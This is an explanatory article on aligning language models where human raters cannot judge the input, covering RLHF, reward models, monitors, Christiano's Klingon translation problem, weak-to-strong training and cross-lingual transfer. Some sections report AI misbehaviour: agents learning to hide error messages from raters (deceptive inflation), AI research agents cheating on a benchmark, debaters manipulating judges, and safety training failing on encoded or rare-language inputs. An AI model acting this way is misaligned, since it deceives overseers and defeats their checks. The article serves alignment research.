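# Aligning AI behaviour on inputs the model can read but human raters cannot

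## What models can read and human raters cannot

In AI alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend, an unreadable input is one that a language model can process but for which the available human raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Raters are the people who judge a model's answers for training or testing. An unreadable input may be a message in cipher, a question in a language none of the raters speaks, or a program longer than anyone will read. Whether an input counts as unreadable depends on who the raters are. A letter in Faroese is unreadable to a team in California but not to one in the Faroe Islands. Unreadable inputs are a problem because developers shape a model's behaviour largely through raters' opinions of its answers, and raters can say little about the quality of an answer they cannot follow.

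### Abilities nobody planned

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or word fragment) of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the prediction slightly better. Developers repeat this on as much text as they can gather. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation of an open model family from Swiss public institutions; the first generation learned from 15 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025), the report on that first generation, lists 1,811 languages in the text.

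A language model can learn Faroese without anyone setting out to teach it, if its training text contains enough of it. Handling Faroese well improves the model's predictions, so training strengthens whatever inside the model makes that possible. Models learn programming languages, chess notation and simple ciphers in the same way. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, note that many writers use "emergent" for all abilities that develop implicitly like this. Under a stricter definition, an ability is emergent only if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. A 2022 catalogue lists 137 such abilities.

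Researchers dispute whether those jumps are real. Some disappear when abilities are scored on a graded scale instead of all-or-nothing, though Berti and colleagues conclude that others remain. The dispute matters less than it may seem for inputs that raters cannot read, because an ability that grew smoothly is just as surprising if nobody was measuring it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists the unpredictable appearance of new capabilities among the technical obstacles to managing AI risk. A developer cannot list in advance everything a model will be able to read, and so cannot hire raters for each item.

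### From judgements to behaviour

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a large pretrained model given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with fragments of web text, including a passage on plant breeders' rights. Turning such a model into an assistant takes further training, and the classic method has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI carried out these steps with about 40 contractors.

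The contractors first wrote model answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate them. The language model then produced several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a rater ranked them by quality. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. Preference data consists of such pairs, each recorded with its prompt and a note of which answer the rater judged better.

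From the preference data the researchers trained a reward model: a language model with a small extra part that outputs a single number, r, for any answer to a given prompt. The link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that the rater picks A is 0.5 if the scores are equal and 0.88 if A leads by two points. Training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. With A two points ahead, the penalty is about 0.13 if the rater picks A and 2.13 if the rater picks B. Because only the difference between scores matters, adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, as Lambert points out, so a score alone has no absolute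 meaning.

The last step is optimisation. The model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person looks at these answers. A second term penalises the model for drifting far from where it started, because the score is a stand-in for quality, and optimising for it hard enough will produce answers that score well without being good. This training can have a large effect. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the pairs, but they still need the pairs.

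Raters who cannot read the answers probably judge them by what they can see, such as length, layout or an assured tone. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, a risk that exists even when the rater can read the text. Such a habit is systematic, so the reward model fits it and optimisation amplifies it. If the raters guessed instead, each answer would win half the time and the penalty would be smallest when r(A) equals r(B), so the reward model would learn no preference to optimise. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), notes more generally that the choice of who supplies the labels determines which distinctions a reward model can learn.

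Agreement among raters is not a reliable sign that they could read the answers they rated. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters agreed about 73% of the time, which is respectable for the task. Raters who could not read the answers and judged them by tone could agree more often than that.

Developers can hire better-qualified raters. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. They required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for code and fluency for other languages. The dataset still covers only 13 natural languages, all widely used, and the smallest, Indonesian, has about 170 comparisons. The conversation before each answer is at most 2,000 words long. The team also removed items with strong disagreement, partly because disagreement can mean that raters missed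 something. This is sensible quality control, but it also removes some of the inputs on which human judgement is weakest.

Open voting by the public covers more languages, but most of them only thinly. *mR3* (2025), a project on multilingual reward models, draws on a set of public votes in 126 languages. English makes up 52% of the votes, Polish, Russian and Chinese together make up another 22%, and the remaining 122 languages share about a quarter.

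### Standing in for the rater

AI feedback replaces the human rater with an AI judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. Xu and colleagues used one for the Apertus models. They had 24 models answer a large set of prompts, and a judge scored each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and following instructions. They then paired the best and worst answers to each prompt, which gave 245,898 pairs. Even at several thousand tokens a pair, this is thousands of times less text than the models were pretrained on. Lambert puts the price of a human comparison at a dollar or more and an AI one at under a cent, but for inputs that human raters cannot read, the greater advantage is that the judge may be able to read them. As a rule of thumb, Lambert says that human preference data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise and a lot of bias.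 A person can catch that bias by checking a sample of English text, but it remains in the data when no available person can read the text.

A constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train a model, or to generate training data for a monitor. In the original method, developed by Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and an AI judge then uses them to choose the better answer in each pair. The principles are in ordinary language, so anyone can read and dispute them, but only someone who reads Faroese can check whether a model has applied them properly to a question in Faroese.

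A monitor is a separate system that watches a model's inputs, outputs or activations (the numbers the model computes along the way) and flags or blocks some of them, without changing the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the common form, a filter for harmful inputs and outputs that developers add when they build a model into a product. A text filter has to understand the text it checks, and a small one that takes little compute may be able to read far less than the model it guards.

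### A missing key, a missing speaker, missing time

Unreadable inputs differ in what the rater lacks, and this decides how much of the lost judgement one can get back.

Raters cannot read encoded text if they lack the key. *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out a mild example, the internet standard Base64. It splits every three bytes of data into four groups of six bits and writes each group as one of 64 printable characters, so "Good morning" becomes R29vZCBtb3JuaW5n. The only "key" is knowledge of the rule, and a rater with a decoder can recover the greeting exactly. A rule like this, which changes how a text looks but not what it says and which a program can reverse, is a meaning-preserving transformation. A true cipher works the same way, but only someone with the key can reverse it. This is useful to researchers, who can hide a text from the raters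 during training and recover it exactly when grading the answers.

A model can misread encoded text that a program recovers exactly. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) includes an enciphered sentence advising patients with hypertension to check their blood pressure. One model decoded the opening as "patience with your expectations" but got most of the rest right. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in that test, but how well a model can read encoded text is still a matter of degree, and a bad answer may come from a misreading.

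With a rare language the rater lacks a speaker. Somebody asks, in Faroese, how long to boil potatoes, and the model replies in Faroese. No program holds a rule that turns the reply into English without loss. Machine translation is the nearest thing, and it makes mistakes. *CAPO* (2025), a study of multilingual preference training, in fact relies on them: it pairs raw machine translations with versions that people have corrected, and treats the corrected one as the preferred answer, since the raw one often contains errors or awkward phrasing. Its eight languages include German, Chinese and Arabic, and none of them is rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems do worse in languages with little digital presence, so translations from Faroese are likely to be worse too. (Specialists call these low-resource languages: there is little text to train on and there are few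 people to hire.)

Translation errors also do not affect all replies in the same way. A translation program may turn a clumsy or half-wrong reply into smooth English, so that the rater grades the translation instead of the reply, or it may garble a good reply, so that the rater marks the model down. A rater who does not know the original language cannot tell which has happened.

Human raters can read any given line of dense code or a long proof, but they don't have time to read every line. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 129 pages and took months to verify, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of AI agents wrote a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The agents took 11 days and produced 13 million lines. At ten seconds a line, a person reading for 2,000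 hours a year would take 18 years to read them all. Anthropic counts about 533,000 supporting lemmas in the proof files, and most of the text is machine-written.

The lack of a human reader matters little in this case, because the computer's check establishes that the proof is correct. Most long work has no such check. A large billing program can pass its tests and still do things its owner would never have agreed to. Raters can be given a summary or a list of the main changes, but a summary, unlike a decoder, leaves things out. Every sentence in it may be accurate, yet it may omit the one line that deletes old customer records. Only someone who has read the whole program would know that the omission matters, and raters are given the summary because they haven't read the program.

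### Mismatched generalisation

Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than the human judgements used in later training. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) hypothesised that a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not reach, so it can respond competently there without the restraint it shows elsewhere. They called this mismatched generalisation. In experiments on leading models of early 2023, they found that safety training could fail on inputs unlike those it had probably covered, even when the models still understood them. They had no access to the training data of the commercial models they tested, so they had to infer what safety training had included.

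If the hypothesis is right, making the model larger won't solve the problem alone, because more pretraining widens the range of inputs the model can read while the safety data stay the same. Wei and colleagues argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The same reasoning applies to honesty and instruction following, which also depend on training that covers only part of what the model can read.

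There is also evidence against the hypothesis. More than 96% of the data that Ouyang and colleagues used was in English, yet their model sometimes followed instructions in other languages. This is called transfer, where behaviour learned on one kind of input appears on another kind that training did not include. The hypothesis is therefore better understood as a claim about how much behaviour transfers, and under what conditions. Transfer is hard to measure because a model that fails to understand a harmful request will usually give a useless reply, which looks like caution in the results. Later experiments with four African languages and an artificial cipher try to distinguish the two.

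## Training a translator for a language no rater speaks: a thought experiment

A developer who wants to check a model's Faroese can pay a Faroese speaker to do it. In 2020 Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed training from human feedback, posed a problem in which nobody can do this checking. A developer has plenty of text in English and in Klingon, which here stands for an alien language, but none of the Klingon text has an English translation and nobody speaks both languages. The developer trains a language model on the mixture until it is fluent in each. The model seems to have what a translator needs, since it can follow a Klingon sentence and express the same idea in English. The problem is to find a training objective that makes it translate as well as it can.

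Christiano did not expect a perfect English sentence every time, because some words will have no equivalent and the model will be unsure of others. The model could still tell the user that an expression is an idiom for great uncertainty, or that a word names a small animal familiar to most Klingon speakers, perhaps a bit like a frog. A good objective would therefore have to reward honest expressions of uncertainty as well as correct sentences.

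### Nobody to imitate and nobody to ask

Imitation needs examples of good translations, and nobody can write them. A reader who replied to Christiano suggested using a prompt instead. The developer writes an English sentence about researchers who have analysed a Klingon phrase, stops just before the sentence gives the rough meaning they settled on, and lets the model finish it. Christiano objected that the model would fill in whatever an English text would probably contain at that point. At best, this is a prediction of what human researchers would conclude after studying Klingon. If those researchers would take an idiom literally, a model that understands both the idiom and the researchers will give the literal reading. A more capable model would only predict the researchers' conclusion more accurately.

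Human ratings don't help either, because a rater who reads two English explanations of a Klingon sentence has no basis for choosing between them. In debate, a method meant for answers that are too hard to judge directly, two copies of a model argue for different answers and narrow their disagreement until a human judge can settle it. In Christiano's example, one debater says the word "qapla" means "great success" and the other says it means "minor success". They can cite passages containing the word, but each passage is weak evidence, and to interpret it they must first agree on what the surrounding words mean, which may be just as contentious. The model may not even be able to produce the evidence, just as people who speak good Spanish can't list the sentences from which they learned a word.

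Methods for translating without matched texts already existed in 2020. Christiano found them impressive but thought they lagged behind what the models understood, and he knew of none that could describe its own uncertainty. They were also specific to translation. A reader sketched another method, which starts from an English text whose opening already has a Klingon translation. A translator model translates the rest and is trained to make the new Klingon less surprising to the language model as a continuation of the old. The reader thought this might get from gibberish to good translations, though without teaching the model to explain itself. But a Klingon passage can follow naturally from the opening and still mean something different from the English, so a low surprise score doesn't show that the translation is accurate.

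Christiano chose translation because the model's knowledge of Klingon rests entirely on its fit to a large body of text, with no argument that a person could check. He expected knowledge of this kind to become common. As long as some human has the relevant knowledge, a developer can look for better-qualified contractors. But models may eventually discover things no human knows, for instance by writing code and learning what works. A model might then predict that a business plan will make a lot of money, without an argument that a person could check. Users who ignore the prediction may fall behind their competitors, but they can test it only by following the plan and seeing the results. Training on results alone raises an old worry in AI safety, that a system will learn to produce the measured result, or to corrupt the measurement, at the expense of what people wanted.

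### A helper for the human

Christiano's own proposal, which he described as a vague hope, adds a second model, the helper. During training on Klingon, the developer shows a human an unfinished passage and asks which word comes next. The human knows no Klingon but can ask the helper what the phrases mean. The developer trains the helper to improve the human's guesses. Later the human uses the same helper to judge proposed translations, and the developer uses these judgements to train the translator by reinforcement learning. The proposal is attractive because the developer can always check the guesses against the actual next word, despite having no correct translations to check against.

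But a helper can improve the guesses without explaining anything. One reader imagined a list of fruit in which the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper can announce the word, or invent a story in which the text discusses a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either way, the human guesses correctly and learns nothing reliable about what the passage means. Another reader hoped that false explanations would eventually lead to wrong guesses, but wasn't sure there would be enough data to correct them all.

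To exclude such helpers, Christiano relied on an idea he had published earlier under the name "learning the prior". A prior is a judgement of how plausible an explanation is before one looks at the data. Write Z for everything the helper would tell a human about Klingon. The developer then searches for the Z with the highest value of

log P(Z) + Σ log P(next word | text so far, Z)

where P stands for the probabilities a human would assign. The sum rewards explanations that help the human predict. The first term rewards explanations that the human finds plausible as an account of a language. A Z that merely lists the upcoming words does extremely well on the sum, so only the first term can rule it out. But a full account of a language is too long for a person to read and assess, and Christiano had no credible way of representing a human's prior over anything so complex. In his replies he was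 slightly more hopeful about translation in particular. There a crude prior might do: the helper should mostly just explain what terms mean, and the prior need not favour one meaning over another.

Readers also proposed a debate in which each debater writes a complete English-Klingon dictionary and the judge decides which one helps more in understanding a random Klingon passage. A wrong entry for "qapla" would make other passages harder to follow, so the debaters don't have to settle the word's meaning in isolation. Christiano thought the idea was nearly the same as his own. He replied that writing whole dictionaries for every debate would take too much work, and that a person with a Spanish-English dictionary is a mediocre translator, so a model that answers questions would be better than a fixed list. He said the best way to test the model's help would be to check whether the human predicts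 the next word more accurately. With those changes, the dictionary debate becomes the helper model again and needs the same prior. The reader who had worked out the debate also saw a danger that a debater could win by manipulating the judge.

### What uninformed ratings teach

If the developer uses ordinary ratings anyway, a small calculation shows the damage. The numbers are invented for illustration. For every Klingon sentence the model offers an accurate translation in awkward English and a wrong one in fluent English. Raters who can't read Klingon choose the fluent one 70% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits these choices best when

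r(fluent) − r(accurate) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Collecting more ratings from the same people only makes the estimate of 0.85 more precise. Suppose instead that a share f of the raters can read Klingon and choose the accurate translation 90% of the time, while the rest choose it 30% of the time. Across all raters, the probability of choosing the accurate translation is 0.9f + 0.3(1 − f), or 0.3 + 0.6f. This exceeds one half only if f is greater than one third.

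| Share of raters who read Klingon | How often raters choose the accurate translation | Reward lead of the accurate translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | −0.85 |
| One tenth | 36% | −0.58 |
| One third | 50% | 0 |
| One half | 60% | +0.41 |
| All | 90% | +2.20 |

A few qualified raters in a large pool are therefore not enough unless the developer knows who they are and gives their votes more weight. If the other raters preferred fluency 90% of the time, half the pool would have to read Klingon.

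Training can turn a modest difference in reward into a large change in the odds. In the ideal case, it multiplies the starting odds between two answers by e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference in reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With Δr at 0.85 and β at 0.1, the factor is nearly 5,000. If the accurate translation were ten times as likely as the fluent mistake before training, the mistake would be almost 500 times as likely as the accurate translation afterwards.

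### Ratings based on part of the picture

In the general case, the rater sees only part of what happened. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a mathematical account of it. Let s be what actually happened and o what the rater sees of it. In translation, s includes whether the English matches the Klingon, while o is only the English. The return G(s) measures how good s is by the rater's own standards. The rater cannot see s and has to rely on a belief B(s|o), the probability of s given o, so the rater's choices reflect an average of G over everything that might have happened. Standard training ignores this and credits the average to the actual s:

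G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′), summed over every possible s′

Training then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over whatever the model does, whereas the rater would want it to maximise J, the average of G.

The Klingon example fits this scheme. Suppose a correct translation is worth 2.2 and a wrong one 0, which matches the Klingon readers' choosing correctly 90% of the time. Raters who don't read Klingon believe that a fluent translation is correct with probability 0.8 and an awkward one with probability 0.415. They value the fluent mistake at 0.8 × 2.2 = 1.76 and the awkward but accurate translation at 0.415 × 2.2 = 0.91, which gives the mistake its lead of 0.85. They overestimate the mistake by 1.76 and underestimate the accurate translation by 1.29.

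Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing the trained model with one that is best by the true measure J. A model shows deceptive inflation if it makes the rater overestimate more, on average, and scores higher on J_obs. This definition covers any systematic production of false beliefs that raises the score, whether or not the model intends to deceive. A model shows overjustification if it makes the rater underestimate less, on average, but scores lower on J. A translator that always gives the fluent mistake meets both definitions. A more typical case of overjustification is a translator that adds a page of grammatical notes to a good one-line translation to look thorough, when the user only wanted the line.

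They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the trained model is best by J_obs but not by J, and the ideal model it is compared with is best by J but not by J_obs. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. G_obs equals G plus any overestimate minus any underestimate. The trained model scores higher than the ideal model on J_obs and lower on J, so J_obs must exceed J by more for the trained model. This requires larger overestimates or smaller underestimates than the ideal model's.

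Lang and colleagues also simulated an AI agent that installs software and can suppress error messages, while the rater sees only the log. If the rater doesn't suspect enough that a silent log may hide an error, training teaches the agent to suppress the messages. In another task, silence can mean success, and a rater who distrusts it pushes the agent to produce needlessly long logs. The agent's behaviour switched at the predicted level of suspicion in both tasks, with four exceptions in the second. These are very small simulations with an artificial rater, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show how often large models behave this way.

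A developer who knows the rater's beliefs can sometimes correct for them. In the Klingon example, where only correctness matters, the developer can divide the reward lead of 0.85 by the difference in belief, 0.385, and recover the true value of 2.2. In general, though, ratings cannot reveal a change to G that averages to zero under the rater's belief for everything the rater might see. In Lang and colleagues' notation, the set of such changes that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce is ker B ∩ im Γ, where Γ is the operation that adds up rewards over time. If this set contains only zero, the ratings determine G up to a constant. Otherwise, the ambiguity remains no matter how many ratings the developer collects or how exactly they know B.

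The example becomes ambiguous if a fluent mistake and an awkward mistake can have different values. If the value of a fluent correct translation falls by 1 and the value of a fluent mistake rises by 4, raters who believe that fluent text is correct with probability 0.8 will choose exactly as before, because 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. A fluent mistake is now worth more than a fluent correct translation, but nobody could tell from the ratings which values the raters hold. In four test cases, building the raters' known beliefs into training gave the best behaviour three times, while ordinary training never did. The failure was a case where some ambiguity remained, and Lang and colleagues attributed one of the successes to luck.

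For Klingon there is a further difficulty. The theory lets the learning system see s and hides it only from the rater. A reward function that gives correct translations 2.2 points more is useless until something can tell which translations are correct, and that is what the developer needed to find out in the first place. One remedy that Lang and colleagues discuss is to let the rater question the model about what it has seen, but they regard the problem of getting at a model's hidden knowledge as unsolved. (Tools that turn a model's activations into text are one attempt at it.)

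### Keeping the experts out of the room

Testing a remedy for the Klingon problem requires someone who can tell whether it worked, but the thought experiment rules out such a person. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed using tasks where such a person exists but takes no part in the training being tested. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Researchers first train a model on data from the more capable group to set a standard. They then try to match that standard using only the less capable group, helped by any tools and procedures that improve its judgement.

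One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French. People fluent in both languages set the standard, and the challenge is to match it using only people who know one of the languages and barely know the other, or who have only a dictionary. In another example, software engineers set the standard and the challenge is to match it using people who can't code. The less capable group might use models that explain technical terms, or split a question among many people. One reader argued that the experts must be absent while this group works, because otherwise the method might succeed only by drawing on the experts' knowledge. Cotra agreed. Another reader suggested giving capable people too little time, which would imitate having code that is too long to read.

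The same reader who insisted on excluding the experts doubted that the puzzle would be easy to solve, because people have faced versions of it for centuries. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve but can't judge the drafting, while the lawyer who can draft it doesn't fully know what the owner wants. They usually end up with a worse contract than an owner with legal training would write. Cotra hoped that some set of tools would work in several fields and for people at several levels of skill. If so, there would be no particular reason to expect them to fail once a model became slightly better than the best experts.

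French is easier than Klingon in that the web is full of French dictionaries, textbooks and translated novels, so a model has seen a great deal of French text paired with translations. Success with raters who know no French may depend on this paired text. Researchers could imitate the Klingon case more closely by using a language whose translations they had removed from the training data.

### A small model in place of the raters

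Weak-to-strong training, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, is a cheaper experiment because it needs no human raters. A small model plays their part. Researchers train it on correct answers, let it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a larger model on those labels. For comparison they train another copy of the larger model on the correct answers. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

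PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

Here "student" is the accuracy of the large model trained on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is 0.75. The PGR is negative if the student scores lower than its teacher.

The original experiments drew the teacher's training examples and the examples it labelled from the same source. Raters facing Klingon would be working with a different source, because their experience comes from languages they can read. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the sources differ. In one test, the teacher learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled distorted ones, and the student did worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of distortion.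 The paper's remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. It starts with examples on which they all agree, then adjusts each teacher's weight as the student learns. On three image datasets with natural shifts, such as scans from a different hospital, RAVEN raised the average PGR from about 2% to 16%.

They also tried preference data, which is closer to the Klingon case. The teachers had learned to judge which answers were helpful and now had to judge which were harmless. Simple weak-to-strong training recovered 22% of the gap and RAVEN 59%. Without the shift, the figures were 23% and 53%, but the training set was only a third as large, so the comparison probably makes the shifted results look better than they should.

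RAVEN depends on teachers that make different mistakes. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their teachers differed only in the random numbers used to start training, which may not reflect the variety of human annotators. Raters who can't read Klingon all lack the same knowledge, so they would approve many of the same fluent mistakes, and a method that starts from their agreement would start from those mistakes. *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test weak supervision where the way labels are produced may drift. Klingon would cause such a drift, because raters who reward accuracy in languages they know would switch to rewarding fluency.

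Another approach is to use the weak labels selectively. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a classifier to estimate whether the strong model can already answer a question correctly. The model is trained on its own answer if so, and on the weak label if not. This recovered 15% to 71% of the gap on three question-answering benchmarks, depending on the benchmark and the teacher.

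Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) came much closer to the ceiling in *Trust Functions*. They trained a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether its label was correct, and kept only the labels the network rated most likely to be correct. They trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions with known answers, then applied it to five other sets. Across eight pairs of teacher and student, the method recovered 93% to 114% of the gap. Values above 100% mean that the filtered labels worked better than the same number of correct ones. The method became less reliable when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

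A trust function trained on French might work for Klingon, since the format is the same. But it needs a teacher whose activations researchers can record, so the teacher would have to be a small model rather than a human rater. That model would need to know at least some Klingon.

AI agents can also search for better training methods. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days improving known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a set of chat tasks. Nine copies of Claude then worked for five more days, costing about $18,000, and reached 0.97. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and it brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on a production model. Some of the agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually correct, so it told the strong model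 to choose that answer and ignored the teacher. The researchers caught and disqualified such entries. An agent working on Klingon translation might find a similar shortcut, which would be much harder to catch because nobody could compare its translations with correct ones.

### Measuring transfer where nobody can grade

All these experiments use tasks for which someone has the right answers, so developers have to assume that the results carry over to tasks for which nobody does. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026) that nobody can directly measure whether they do. The paper concerns plans to hand alignment research to AI agents. Much of that research involves tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train agents on human approval,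 the remaining errors will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

A developer could instead train the model on a related task that people can grade and rely on transfer. For example, a developer who wants an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But someone would have to judge the new experiments to find out whether the skill had carried over, and the developer chose the substitute because no one could judge them. The same problem arises when a translator trained on French ratings works on Klingon, because no one can score its Klingon, however exact its French scores are. Bowkis and colleagues see only two ways forward, a theory good enough to predict transfer or a better way of grading the real task. They doubt that breaking the real task into smaller questions will suffice, partly because errors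 in the answers are often connected. The debate about "qapla" has this weakness, since misreading one common word could distort dozens of the passages that the debaters cite.

One reader of the paper thought it overstated the danger of false confidence. The reader argued that people who know AI-generated research contains errors they can't locate will give it less weight, so the main harm will be slow progress. This is plausible for a careful research team, but less reassuring for a user who needs a translation today and can't get one any other way.

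The best reply builds on experiments that Bowkis and colleagues themselves recommend. Some would use tasks that experts can grade and non-experts can't, much as Cotra suggested, and others would use research problems whose solutions appeared only after the model's training data ended. Carlsmith (2025) had similarly argued in *Can We Safely Automate Alignment Research?* that because people are fairly good at evaluating ordinary empirical science, AI agents could do a great deal of empirical work on how to judge research that is harder to evaluate.

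For translation, this would mean repeating the French experiment with many languages. Each time, the researchers would train the model without the language's speakers, have them grade the translations afterwards, and record how quality depends on the amount of text and the language's distance from English. They could then predict the result for a new language before its speakers grade it. A long run of correct predictions would be evidence for the prediction about Klingon, even though nobody could grade the Klingon translations.

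I see no flaw in this way of testing predictions, but the results so far give little reason to expect a simple pattern.

The method that closed almost the whole gap on Anthropic's chat tasks closed less than half of the gap on code. Every language in such a series would also be a human one, with words for things people know, and an alien language might differ in the respect that matters. With real languages, the developer can at least hire a few speakers after training to check whether ratings given in one language have improved the answers in another.

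## Human preferences collected in English, applied to other languages

InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues trained in 2022 with mostly English-speaking raters, was an early sign that ratings in one language could improve answers in others. It sometimes followed instructions in other languages, and it could summarise computer code and answer questions about it, although both other languages and code were rare in the feedback data. Ouyang and colleagues found this exciting because it suggested that feedback might produce the desired behaviour even on inputs that nobody had supervised directly.

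The evidence was thin because the team only tried some prompts by hand and published a few examples. They gave no success rate for any language, so "sometimes" could mean nearly always in French and almost never in Swahili. The training data contained a little text in other languages, and we can't tell from the examples whether the model needed it. The trained model also translated worse than the original GPT-3, so the feedback had not simply improved its command of other languages.

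Jan Leike, one of the two team leads, later wrote on Twitter that the team still didn't know why the model behaved this way and that he wished someone would figure it out. Some readers thought the behaviour needed little explanation. One compared it to teaching a system to drive red cars and finding that it can drive blue ones. On this view, the model had learned to follow instructions and could already read other languages, so it followed instructions in those languages too. The same reader contrasted this with CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. Two goals had fitted the training equally well, and the agent had learned the wrong one. For instruction following, the reader could see only one natural way to generalize to Chinese.

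English data that fits a model that follows instructions in every language is also consistent with a model that follows them in English but only continues the text in other languages. A model that sometimes follows instructions in other languages is somewhere between the two. Other readers pointed out that being unsurprised by a result is different from being able to explain it. People in 10,000 BC were not surprised when lightning started a fire, but they didn't know why it did.

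### Features shared across languages

One explanation offered in that discussion was that feedback mostly changes the parts of a model that process ideas, and that these parts are much the same for every language. Other parts turn words into ideas and back. Changing the shared parts would then affect the model's behaviour in every language it can process.

Researchers have since found shared parts of this kind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Anthropic examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models at the time, by breaking its activations down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with a recognisable concept. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model activated the same features for smallness and oppositeness each time. These triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language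 of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

English dominates most training text, but the features that models share across languages don't seem to depend on that dominance. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on mixtures with different shares of English and found that shared features formed even when no language dominated. Altering a small set of features in a model's last layers could also switch the language of its answer, so a model seems to determine much of the content before the language.

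These experiments show that the shared parts exist, but not that feedback in English changes them rather than parts that handle only English. One could test this by comparing the model's features before and after feedback training. Without that test, the explanation is plausible but incomplete.

Behaviour should transfer less well to languages the model knows poorly. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found this pattern in nine base models trained with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Improvements carried over well between languages with a large or moderate amount of text. For Swahili and Telugu, training in other languages helped less and training in the language itself helped more. English was often not the best language to train in. For two of the models, training in Bengali improved performance in Chinese more than training in any other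 language tested.

### Reusing an English reward model

A reward model is built from a language model, so it may also share features across languages. If it does, a reward model trained on English comparisons can score Spanish answers without any Spanish ratings.

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, tested whether a reward model trained on human ratings in one language could improve a model's answers in another. The tasks were summarising documents in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, and open-ended chat in English, Spanish and Russian. For both tasks they used best-of-n, in which the model writes several answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. For summaries they also used reinforcement learning. Speakers of the target language preferred the new answers to those the model gave without the reward model in up to 70% of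 cases or slightly more, where 50% would mean no improvement.

Reward models trained on another language sometimes did better than the one trained on the target language. Wu and colleagues suggest that every reward model learns accidental biases from its data, such as scoring certain words too highly. A model that writes in Spanish can exploit a Spanish reward model's bias by using those words, but it will rarely write the German words that a German reward model scores too highly. They found some support for this: a simple formula based only on which words occurred explained 65% of the variation in a reward model's scores on its own language, and 63% on another. The difference is small, and using a reward model from another language does not protect against biases that are the same in every language, such as favouring long answers.

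Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, directly compared reusing an English reward model with training one on translated data. They machine-translated 86,000 English comparisons into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained one reward model on each version, starting from Llama or Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. They tested the reward models on a benchmark that they had also translated from English. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the reward model picked the better answer.

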